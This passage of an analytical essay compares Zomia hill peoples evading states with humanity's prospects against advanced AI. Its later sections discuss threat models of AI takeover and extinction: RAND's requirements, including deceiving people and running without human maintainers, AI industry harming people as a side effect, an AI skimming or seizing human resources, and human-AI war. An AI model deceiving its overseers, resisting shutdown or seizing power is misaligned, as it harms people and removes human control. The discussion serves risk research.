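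The periodic collapse of lowland states is the weakest explanation for hill independence that lasted centuries. Lieberman found that the periods of collapse in Burma, Siam and Vietnam became shorter and less disruptive over time. Collapse also endangered people in the hills, because defeated armies such as the Black Flags could move in.

### Could not, or did not care to?

A state may stay out of the hills because they are too difficult to rule or because it has little to gain there, and the people living there may not be able to tell which. Scott mostly emphasised the difficulty. He thought states wanted to count, tax and standardise everyone they could reach, so the hill peoples escaped because they were out of reach. In *Standoffish States*, Slater and Kim (2015) argue instead that a government mainly aims to prevent challenges to its rule, and often has no wish to administer people who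 pose none.

A government that does not administer a region in the ordinary way may still use violence there. Slater and Kim describe four substitutes for ordinary administration: ruling through local strongmen, setting groups against one another, terrorising rebels with military force, and driving people out. They call states that use these methods "standoffish", though they stress that the people subjected to them often suffer both brutality and neglect, without the benefits of citizenship.

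Their best case is Malaya. Between 1942 and 1945, thousands of Chinese residents fled Japanese repression in the cities and settled at the edge of the jungle. After the war the British mostly ignored these squatters, although many lived just outside major towns. When communists among them rebelled in 1948, the government at first relied on force. In 1950 it began moving squatters into guarded "New Villages", but it did little to administer the villages until 1952, after rebels had killed the most senior British official in the country. The government could have reached the squatters earlier, but it took an interest in them only when they became a danger.

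When peasant rebels known as the Huks threatened the Philippine government around 1950, the defence minister, Ramon Magsaysay, disbanded the landlords' private guards and put the army and constabulary under one command. Once the rebellion was under control, the state largely went back to neglecting the countryside, and the provincial elites recovered their power.

Burma is a less certain case. The army's "four cuts" campaigns emptied villages instead of registering and taxing them, and Slater and Kim contrast this with the old kings' desire for manpower. But they also describe a civil administration that could hardly collect revenue. A government may drive people out because it can't govern them, so the expulsions don't show that it didn't want to. The army's conscription drive since 2024 also suggests that its interest in manpower can return.

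The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when circumstances change:

| Change | If the state *could not* govern the hills | If it *did not care to* |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap road reaches a poor, peaceful district | Officials soon follow | Little changes |
| A rebellion starts in an accessible district | Officials are already there | The state arrives for the first time |
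| The rebellion ends | Officials stay | They may leave |
| The army gets aircraft | It uses them to supply new outposts | It may only bomb |

The modern evidence is mixed, but much of it suggests that states left the hills alone because they had little interest in governing them, not because they were unable to. Thailand paid little attention to its northern mountains until communists recruited there, then built roads into the rebel areas as part of the war. Myanmar's jets can strike districts that its officials cannot safely enter, which fits either explanation, because the army may want to govern these places but lack the soldiers. Inability better explains the case of the old Burmese kings, who badly wanted manpower.

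Any improvement in transport or surveillance could threaten a population that stays independent because it is hard to reach. If a population is independent because the state has no interest in it, it can live safely beside even a very capable state, but a new mineral, a new crop or a single assassination could quickly change that. Technology can also create that interest, since a railway may make a previously inaccessible copper deposit worth mining.

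### Staying free and staying alive

The conditions that let a group govern itself are not quite the same as those that keep its members alive.

| Condition | Effect on autonomy | Effect on survival |
|---|---|---|
| Costly access | Protects it until the cost falls or the prize grows | Can protect scattered people even after their group has lost its territory |
| Pursuer wants live workers | Harms it by giving a reason for capture | Discourages deliberate killing, though many may die during capture |
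| Land of little use | Protects it | Leaves people somewhere to live |
| Rival states | Protects it if neither side moves first | Offers somewhere to flee |
| Useful trade | Protects it while the sellers are hard to replace | Gives the buyer a reason to keep them alive |
| State collapse | Can restore it | Often harms it through war and hunger |
| Small threat | Reduces the reason to conquer | Reduces the reason to exterminate |

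Difficult access protects a people more against extermination than against conquest. An army can rule a district by holding the main villages and the roads between them, but to kill everyone it would have to find every family in the forest, and the last few would be the hardest to find. A state would have to want extermination very badly to make that effort.

After a conquest, survival depends largely on what the new rulers do, and access to land, food and medicine can matter more than whether the government is hostile. The Jarai of Vietnam lost control of most of their land, yet their numbers kept growing. In parts of Laos, death rates were higher in villages that officials had resettled near the roads, although nobody had set out to kill the villagers.

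A people can also disappear through assimilation. The descendants of many captives in the lowland kingdoms took the name and language of their captors.

A group's autonomy does not guarantee the safety of its weaker members or neighbours. Clunan complains that Scott says little about people caught between states and the armed groups that resist them, though these people may be the majority. Hill raiders captured other hill people who also lived outside the state and sold them as slaves.

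## Could an advanced AI reach people who scatter and hide?

Scattering helped hill people because it made them hard to find and even harder to govern. Advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed human experts in most fields and can act on their own, could make both easier. A government that uses AI would still need soldiers and officials on the ground, at least for now. A misaligned AI, one pursuing goals its makers and users did not intend, might not try to govern or tax anyone, so scattering would have to protect people from a very different kind of threat.

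### The price of watching

Surveillance used to take a lot of labour. A camera running nonstop records 8,760 hours of footage a year, more than four full-time workers could watch. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, from March 2026, estimates that the United States has 100 million security cameras. If each one needed its own watcher around the clock, watching them all would take over 400 million people, more than the country's population.

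The podcast also estimates the cost of using AI for the same work. It assumes that a model examines one image from each camera every ten seconds, that each image counts as 1,000 tokens (the units of data by which companies price AI), and that a million tokens cost 10 cents. The cost would then be about $315 per camera a year, or roughly $30 billion for the whole country. If the price kept falling tenfold a year, as the podcast predicts, the total would be $300 million two years later. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, puts the price at roughly 10 cents per hour of video, or about $88 billion a year for the same cameras, which is still less than 1 per cent of the cost of guards at $15 an hour.

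Both figures leave out the cameras and the people who would act on what the models found. But footage is also becoming easier to use. Schneier on Security's *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026) points out that people can now ask an AI questions about a video in ordinary language.

China has gone furthest in AI surveillance. It has over 600 million surveillance cameras, according to Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney's essay *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026). They describe Lao Duan, whom the authorities had blacklisted because he lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, the city's system recognised his face at a junction and displayed his name and identity number on a large billboard. Chinese authorities also use AI to censor online content and to help recommend court sentences, according to press coverage collected in the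 OECD's *China's AI-Driven Censorship and Surveillance Target Human Rights* (2025). CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) reports that China is exporting such tools. Schneier and Penney report that the US Department of Homeland Security is rapidly expanding its use of facial recognition and social media monitoring.

### Still no road to the village

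Most of this equipment is in places that governments already control. A camera needs electricity, a data connection and somebody to repair it. Satellites can spot a swidden fire but can't identify who lit it. Myanmar's army can hit a hilltop with a drone but may lack the soldiers to hold it.

The invented hill district in the previous section was worth 150 silver coins a year to a king and cost 250 to hold, 120 in pay and 130 in transport. Suppose software replaced clerks and lookouts who were paid 45 coins in total, and transport costs fell in proportion because fewer people needed food. The district would then cost about 156 coins, not counting the software. The king would still stay out, but another small saving would make the district worth holding.

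AI could also help rulers whose officials lie to them, as the Burmese kings' officials did. A program that counted roofs in satellite images would have found the houses that were missing from the Rangoon register of 1810. But according to a 2026 essay on AI and bureaucracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute, officials will probably find new ways to deceive their superiors. Chinese officials whose careers depend on growth figures have long manipulated those figures. If their superiors start relying on a language model's reports, the officials can manipulate the documents the model reads.

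The essay gives another reason for caution. Developers train models to do well on average, even if they do worse in rare cases, including those involving small groups that seldom appear in the training data. Akha villagers are one such group. This gives them little protection, because a system that misreads them may take them for smugglers as easily as it overlooks them. Governments that punish open dissent also have few examples of it for training a model to predict unrest.

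*Seeing Like a Data Structure*, published on Schneier on Security, applies Scott's idea of legibility to these systems. Software now does the simplifying that people once did by hand to make the world readable to officials. The result is only approximate, and the person in charge may not understand it, whereas a Burmese king could read his own register.

The biggest change would come if machines replaced soldiers as well as clerks. Dwarkesh Podcast predicts that within 20 years AIs, including robots, will make up 99 per cent of the workforce in the army, the government and private business. It also notes that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 because border guards refused to shoot. Machine soldiers might never refuse, and they would not run away like ten of the 22 conscripts at the school in Ye-U. They would need power and spare parts instead of rice. Armies of that kind do not exist yet, but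 if they come, a government could hold remote hills without most of the expenses that used to keep it out.

### RAND's attempt to prove itself wrong

Governments normally want to rule people, or at least to keep them quiet. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study led by Michael Vermeer at RAND, an American research institute, considered an AI that wanted everyone dead. The researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because they reasoned that humans were too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. This reasoning extends the hill peoples' strategy of scattering to the whole species.

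The team then looked for a counterexample. They examined whether an AI could kill every human being using any of three dangers often called existential: nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate. A catastrophe that left enough people to rebuild did not count. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that they asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

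The RAND team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They could not rule out engineered disease, but the main obstacle was dispersal, since isolated communities would cut themselves off and the AI would have to reach them some other way. The climate scenario was the strongest challenge to their hypothesis. The report calls it "a potential falsification" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025), though the team was unsure what AI would contribute to it. Vermeer concludes that causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible.

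An AI would need four things, and the team concluded that it would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. the ability to connect with the computer systems that run key physical equipment;
3. a way to keep running after the people who maintain it are gone;
4. enough skill at persuasion or deception to get people's help without being discovered.

The third requirement is like the problem an army faced in the hills, where it starved once it lost its supply line. Present AI depends on people to run power stations, replace broken parts and make chips. An AI that killed too many of these people too early would stop running, possibly while many isolated communities were still alive.

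Today's systems do not meet all these requirements. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* judged that they could not cause humanity to lose control, according to the September 2026 Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all*. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own, so this judgement could soon be out of date.

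### An AI with its own factories

A month after the RAND report, the Existential Risk Observatory replied with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that a system far more intelligent than the researchers would not be limited to their three methods. It also thinks they used the wrong threshold, because conquerors rarely need to kill everyone to take control. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The group argues that an AI that took control this way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

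The Dutch example applies less well to people who live like the old hill societies. The Netherlands was flat and densely settled, and a general could surrender for nearly all of it, but nobody could have surrendered for the Chin. Most people today, however, live much more like the Dutch of 1940. If the governments and industries that feed them gave in, a few scattered communities could not reverse the surrender.

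A commenter on the reply complains that it names no concrete way for an AI to kill everyone. The complaint is fair, since nobody can test an argument that relies on methods too clever to describe. Still, the two sides disagree more about whether an AI will ever have what it would need than about what that is. MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, regards human extinction as the default outcome if they don't.

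Much depends on whether AI-run factories could build robots, power stations and computer chips without human help. If they could, the AI would meet RAND's third requirement. It would also already control a great deal of physical equipment, and it would have less need to deceive people because it would no longer need their labor. RAND's finding that extinction would be very hard is weak evidence about that situation.

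Scattering would also protect people much less. Armies gave up looking for the last few families in a forest because their patrols had to eat, fell ill and had other work to do. Machines that could build more machines would face far fewer such limits on how long they could search.

### Harm without a search

When a government dams a river, the reservoir floods every house in the valley, including any its officials never registered. Nobody has to find the residents. A change to the air or the climate would work the same way on a much larger scale, because even a well-scattered community would still need to breathe and grow food.

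RAND's team thought that climate changes large enough to threaten extinction could not happen by accident, because an AI would have to hide its actions from human observers. This argument holds only while people can still stop the AI. After that, it would have no need to hide and could do the same damage as a side effect of something else.

People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and nearly all of it becomes waste heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is about 0.04 watts per square metre, too little to matter much. An industry running on nuclear power and using a hundred times as much energy would release about 4 watts per square metre, which would warm the planet roughly as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. A thousand times as much energy would have ten times that effect, far beyond anything that people or their crops have lived through.

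This is only an illustration, and an AI might limit the heat it produces because computers need cooling too. It's also unclear whether it would want so much industry or care who lived nearby. But people in the remotest hills would be exposed to this danger along with everyone else.

### What survivors could rebuild

If a catastrophe killed 99.99 per cent of humanity, more than 800,000 people would still be alive. Vermeer thinks even a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

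The survivors would have to reach one another, though. If the 800,000 lived in bands of fifty, spread evenly over all the land outside Antarctica, each band would be about 90 kilometres from the next. At the speeds used earlier for a porter carrying rice, that is nearly four days' walk on flat ground and nine in the hills. Real survivors would be less evenly spread, so some would have closer neighbours. Even so, at Reid's usual growth rate of 0.2 per cent a year, they would need about 4,600 years to get back to eight billion.

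The RAND report warns that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so humans could still go extinct long after an attack had failed to kill everyone.

Hiding also makes recovery harder. The Karen in the hiding villages kept their families alive by splitting up, but gave up most of their schooling and trade. The Hmong around Phou Bia have lived in small groups for half a century without gaining the numbers or wealth to resist the Lao army. To recover, people need to store food, train specialists and gather in larger settlements, all of which make them easier to find. If a hostile AI were still looking for them, they would have to choose between staying hidden and recovering.

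The hill peoples sometimes regained their freedom because the kingdom below them collapsed. An AI might break down too, but the Existential Risk Observatory expects that people who lost control to one would probably never regain it. A band that the AI hadn't detected could still choose its own headman and decide where to plant, but it would have no say over what the AI did to the rivers or the climate, and it could lose its land whenever the AI found a use for it.

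## Would an advanced AI have reason to leave a weaker population alone?

A lowland king who cared nothing about a hill village usually left it alone because holding it would have taken more resources than it yielded. An AI that cared nothing about people might behave differently. If its machines could reach their land easily, it would gain a little by using it. People's safety would then depend on whether they had something the AI could not get without them, or on whether it wanted them to survive.

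### Robbing people once or every year

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that even a selfish AI might hold back. He imagines a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) that gives human welfare no weight and whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc, steal all of it, or "skim" by taking a moderate share and leaving the rest. The AI buys if governments can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than they lose from the theft itself, but the cases where nobody can punish the AI are harder.

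Let S be what the AI gains by taking everything now, and s what it gains in each later year, after people have fled or stopped producing. Let T be its yearly gain from skimming. Its patience is δ, a number between 0 and 1, so that a gain of 10 next year is worth 10δ to it today. It skims if

T ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs ÷ (1 − δ).

The left side is the value of skimming for ever. The right side is one large haul followed by small ones. The condition simplifies to

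δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2. The AI then skims if its patience, δ, is at least 0.5. If δ is 0.9, skimming is worth 60 to the AI and taking everything is worth 28, so it skims. If δ is 0.4, skimming is worth 10 and taking everything is worth about 11.3, so it takes everything.

The result changes if the AI loses less when people leave:

| Yearly gain after people leave (s) | Least patience at which the AI skims |
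|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 5.9 | 0.98 |
| 6 or more | No value below 1 is enough |

An AI whose machines could run the mines almost as well without people might have an s of 8. With a patience of 0.9, it would value taking everything at 82 and skimming at 60. Patience would no longer protect people, because an AI that cared more about the future would gain more by replacing them.

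Thompson rules this case out by assuming that T is greater than s. Under that assumption, some degree of patience is always enough, and he thinks an AI would probably be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. But an AI that does not need human work could take everything even if it were very patient.

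### Rivals, a single ruler and payment in advance

In Thompson's first case without punishment, several AIs each control their own territory and cannot rob one another. If one AI takes everything people produce, they can move part of their production to a rival that takes less. This creates what he calls a "market for theft", in which each AI limits what it takes to keep its producers. Lowland kings faced similar competition, but they also hunted down subjects who left. An AI that valued human work would have the same reason to stop people from leaving, but the model does not include that option.

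If one AI dominates, people have nowhere to go, but they will still produce less if they expect to lose everything they produce. Thompson follows the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in his subjects' output because he takes a share of it every year. A dominant AI would therefore tax people instead of ruining them, and might commit itself to a fixed tax so that they would produce more. If it enslaved them, it would provide food, education and medical care as far as these raised output. This incentive does not protect people whose work is worth less than it costs to keep them alive, such as those who are very old or ill.

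Burmese kings had the same interest in their subjects, yet some drove them away, partly because officials lied to the crown. An AI would probably know much better what each household could bear, so it would be less likely to ruin people by mistake. Households would also find it harder to keep anything back.

In Thompson's third case, the AI has only one chance to take from people and no stake in what they produce later. He adapts Peter Leeson's study of traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing, so an AI that wants more has to pay in advance. If the goods are worth 5 to it and its best alternative is worth 4, it will pay if it values a slightly delayed gain at least four-fifths as much as an immediate one, and otherwise it will ignore the people.

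Hill gatherers had some of this bargaining power, because a court could not seize forest goods that nobody had collected. They could also still eat if they refused to sell. Most people today buy their food, and a city that stopped trading would go hungry within days. *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026) defines autonomy roughly as being able to survive and carry out one's plans even when others are hostile, and argues that pursuing efficiency often weakens it. A society that grew rich by trading with AIs could gradually become unable to stop trading with them.

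The threat also fails if the AI wants the land itself. Thompson's model includes the zinc that people produce but not the land they live on, so families who produce almost nothing are safe in the model. The coffee settlers in Vietnam's Central Highlands did not care how little the previous occupants had grown there.

### What is a human worker worth?

Thompson defends his assumption that the AI would value human work by appealing to comparative advantage, the theory that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an hour of the AI's computing is worth 1,000 coins if it designs machines and 10 if it runs a mine. A person can produce only 5 coins' worth of zinc in an hour, but the AI still does better to leave the mining to people and spend its time on design.

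Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that the theory of comparative advantage assumes the workers will continue to exist. It did not save horses from slaughter once cars had replaced them, because their work was not always worth the hay they ate. Nor did it guarantee that European colonists would profit more from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land. Similarly, if a miner produces 40 coins' worth of zinc a day, but machines could produce 100 coins' worth using the land and energy that support the miner, the AI gains 60 coins a day by replacing the miner.

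*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) adds that nobody needs to trade with people they can rob or force to work. This weakens Thompson's argument less than Yudkowsky's objection does, because Thompson already assumes that the AI will steal if stealing pays. Yudkowsky's objection gives a reason to think that s could be greater than T. According to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who built a tool to illustrate the theory of comparative advantage, also accepts that it is not enough to ensure that people flourish.

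People could lose this protection even if AIs did exactly what their owners wanted. The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* argues that once AI can do most work, governments and companies will lose their incentive to care about ordinary people. It compares them with states that live on oil revenue and so have little reason to educate or employ their citizens. A padi state was in almost the opposite position, because its king was worse off whenever a subject died or ran away.

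Oil has not had this effect everywhere. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its government has spent much of the revenue on its citizens. The danger is probably greatest where people's labour is their only leverage over their rulers. AI could weaken other kinds of leverage too, for instance if machines replaced soldiers.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people might pay it to do less damage, and would offer more as the harm grew. But they may have nothing the AI wants, however willing they are to pay. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if Arnault wanted one, he could buy it more cheaply elsewhere.

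### The price of sparing the Earth

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. He had argued in more detail in 2023 that an indifferent AI could use both the energy stored in living things and the Sun's light, without having to choose between them. It would have a second reason to act against people, because people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival even if its makers were not. Soares thought that killing people might be easier than watching them forever.

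Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people. He guessed that killing them would increase its resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Most of the loss from sparing them would come from delay, because an AI that expanded as fast as possible would wreck the climate. Keeping the Earth habitable might slow it down by about a month. Since the AI would lose so little, even a very slight preference for people to live or die would decide whether it spared them.

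Christiano thought it quite plausible that an advanced AI would slightly prefer people to survive. Humans spend money on wildlife and many other things that bring them no profit, and an AI's preferences might be just as mixed. The AI might also spare people because it was unsure what other powers it would meet. Someone else, perhaps a distant civilisation, might care about human survival and be willing to trade for it. Even so, he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 per cent.

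Yudkowsky accepts that an advanced AI would lose very little by leaving the Earth its sunlight, but denies that this gives the AI a reason to do so. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it. If the AI collects sunlight on a huge scale, it will let some through to the Earth only if its goals favor doing so.

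These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Soares said he was describing a completely indifferent AI, while Christiano was mainly asking how likely complete indifference is. Soares also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care about something similar to people. But he expected it to replace people with something it preferred, much as people who set out to preserve nature might redesign it to end wild animals' suffering. Nobody can yet measure how likely an AI is to care a little, or tell whether it would care about people as they are.

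Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) puts rough numbers on the disagreement. It gives an 85 per cent chance that an AI that had seized power would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough. Together these imply about a 70 per cent chance that the motive exists and is enough to stop the AI's industry from killing people. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively wanted to kill, it estimates a 25 per cent chance of extinction and an average death toll of about half of all people.

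The numbers are guesses, but the reasons a small motive to leave a weaker population alone might fail are useful. An impatient AI might refuse to wait even a month. Several AIs might be racing one another, and any that slowed down would lose a large share of its resources. Or an AI might never get round to such a minor priority, as often happens in human organisations.

Redwood Research also points out that an AI could keep people alive in a shelter while it boiled the oceans. Those people would survive, but with less freedom than almost anyone in the Zomia hills had.

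An AI might want very little. Yudkowsky imagines one that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. The company that made it would regard it as a failure and build another. An AI like this would therefore protect people only if it also prevented more ambitious ones from taking over.

### Wolves, jellyfish and survivors

A more general argument for optimism is that creatures with conflicting goals often live side by side. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, probably because the monkeys' presence helps the wolves catch rodents. When jellyfish sting people, the people usually swim somewhere else. Greater ability makes it easier to cooperate with others or avoid them, as well as to kill them. On this view, we have no reason to expect a powerful AI to choose killing more often than other creatures have.

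The species we can observe today are the ones that have survived, which biases the evidence. Scott's evidence about the hill peoples has the same weakness. People have also wiped out many rainforest species without any conflict, by clearing the forest. Jellyfish have fared better, partly because people don't want to farm the open sea.

Even if most pairs of species coexist, that is weak evidence that a pair will coexist when one side wants to use the other's land. The wolves and monkeys are a better case for optimism, since each side gains something from the other. This comparison applies to an advanced AI only if people would have something to offer it.

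### Bargaining before it is too late

The arguments so far mostly assume that the AI has already won or cannot lose. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* considers AIs with roughly human levels of power and goals that conflict with humanity's. Neither side could then be sure of winning, and a war would destroy things that both wanted.

Suppose the two sides are competing for resources worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning, and a war would destroy a fifth of the total. Each side can therefore expect half of 0.8, or 0.4, from fighting. Any division that gives both sides more than 0.4 is better for both than war.

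The two sides may fail to agree if they judge their chances of winning differently. If the AIs put their chance at 80 per cent and people put their own at 70 per cent, the AIs will expect 0.64 from war and people will expect 0.56. Together they want 1.2, but there is only 1 to divide. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely because AI abilities are hard to measure and there has never been a war of this kind. Many people might also refuse to believe that an AI could be a party to a bargain.

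A shift in power can cause war even when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose people have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only a 10 per cent chance next year. Resources are worth 1 each year, and war destroys a fifth of them, leaving the winner with 0.8 in both years. If people fight now, they can expect 0.56 a year, or 1.12 in total. If they wait, the AIs can offer them everything this year, but next year the AIs need offer only 0.08, which is what people could then expect from fighting. Waiting therefore gives people at most 1.08, so they fight now unless the AIs can credibly promise to be generous later.

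The native chieftains of southwestern China faced a similar problem, as the court gradually became able to govern without them. AI abilities could change much faster than the court's did, and even faster if an AI improved its successors.

Goldstein also doubts that the two sides could agree on limits once a war had begun. Human armies have often stopped at a coastline or border, or spared civilians in the hope that the enemy would do the same. AIs might have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return, and their data centres might stand inside human cities. Distance helped protect the hills because human armies usually weaken as they move further from home, but Goldstein sees no obvious equivalent in a war with AIs.

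Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AIs property and contract rights so that they have more to gain from peace. He also considers giving them a territory, such as Antarctica, so that there would be a clear border to respect. People would have to do all of this while they still have something to bargain with. Goldstein says his model does not apply to vastly stronger AIs, which might lose as little in a war with humanity as a person loses by stepping on an anthill.

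### One AI or several?

Thompson counts rivalry between AIs as a protection, whereas Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Both can be right, depending on whether AIs need human work. If they do, each has a reason to attract people, or at least to keep them alive. Otherwise, the farmland and air that people depend on are resources an AI could use against its rivals. A month's delay would make almost no difference in the long run to a single AI, but it might cause an AI in a close race to fall behind and lose.

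The same distinction changes most of the conditions that protected hill peoples:

| Condition in the hills | If the AI needs human work | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger side wants live workers | It has a reason to keep people alive, and to stop them from leaving | No protection |
| Useful trade | Protects people who can afford to refuse a sale | Protects only those who offer something it cannot get more cheaply |
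| Several rival powers | People may be able to move to the one that takes least | A race may make sparing people too costly |
| Land of little use | Leaves people room to live without competing with the AI | Lasts only until the AI finds a use for the land |
| People pose little threat | Lets the AI allow them some freedom | Removes one reason to kill them |

AI companies still depend on people to build and run their data centres, so the middle column is closer to the present. That could change gradually as machines take over one job after another, and some groups of people would lose their value to an AI long before others.

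People would have a harder time posing little threat than most hill villages did. A village could stop raiding and still defend itself, but people who knew how to build a rival superintelligence would remain dangerous to an advanced AI even without weapons. To seem harmless, they would have to lose the ability to build one, which might also be their only remaining way to resist.
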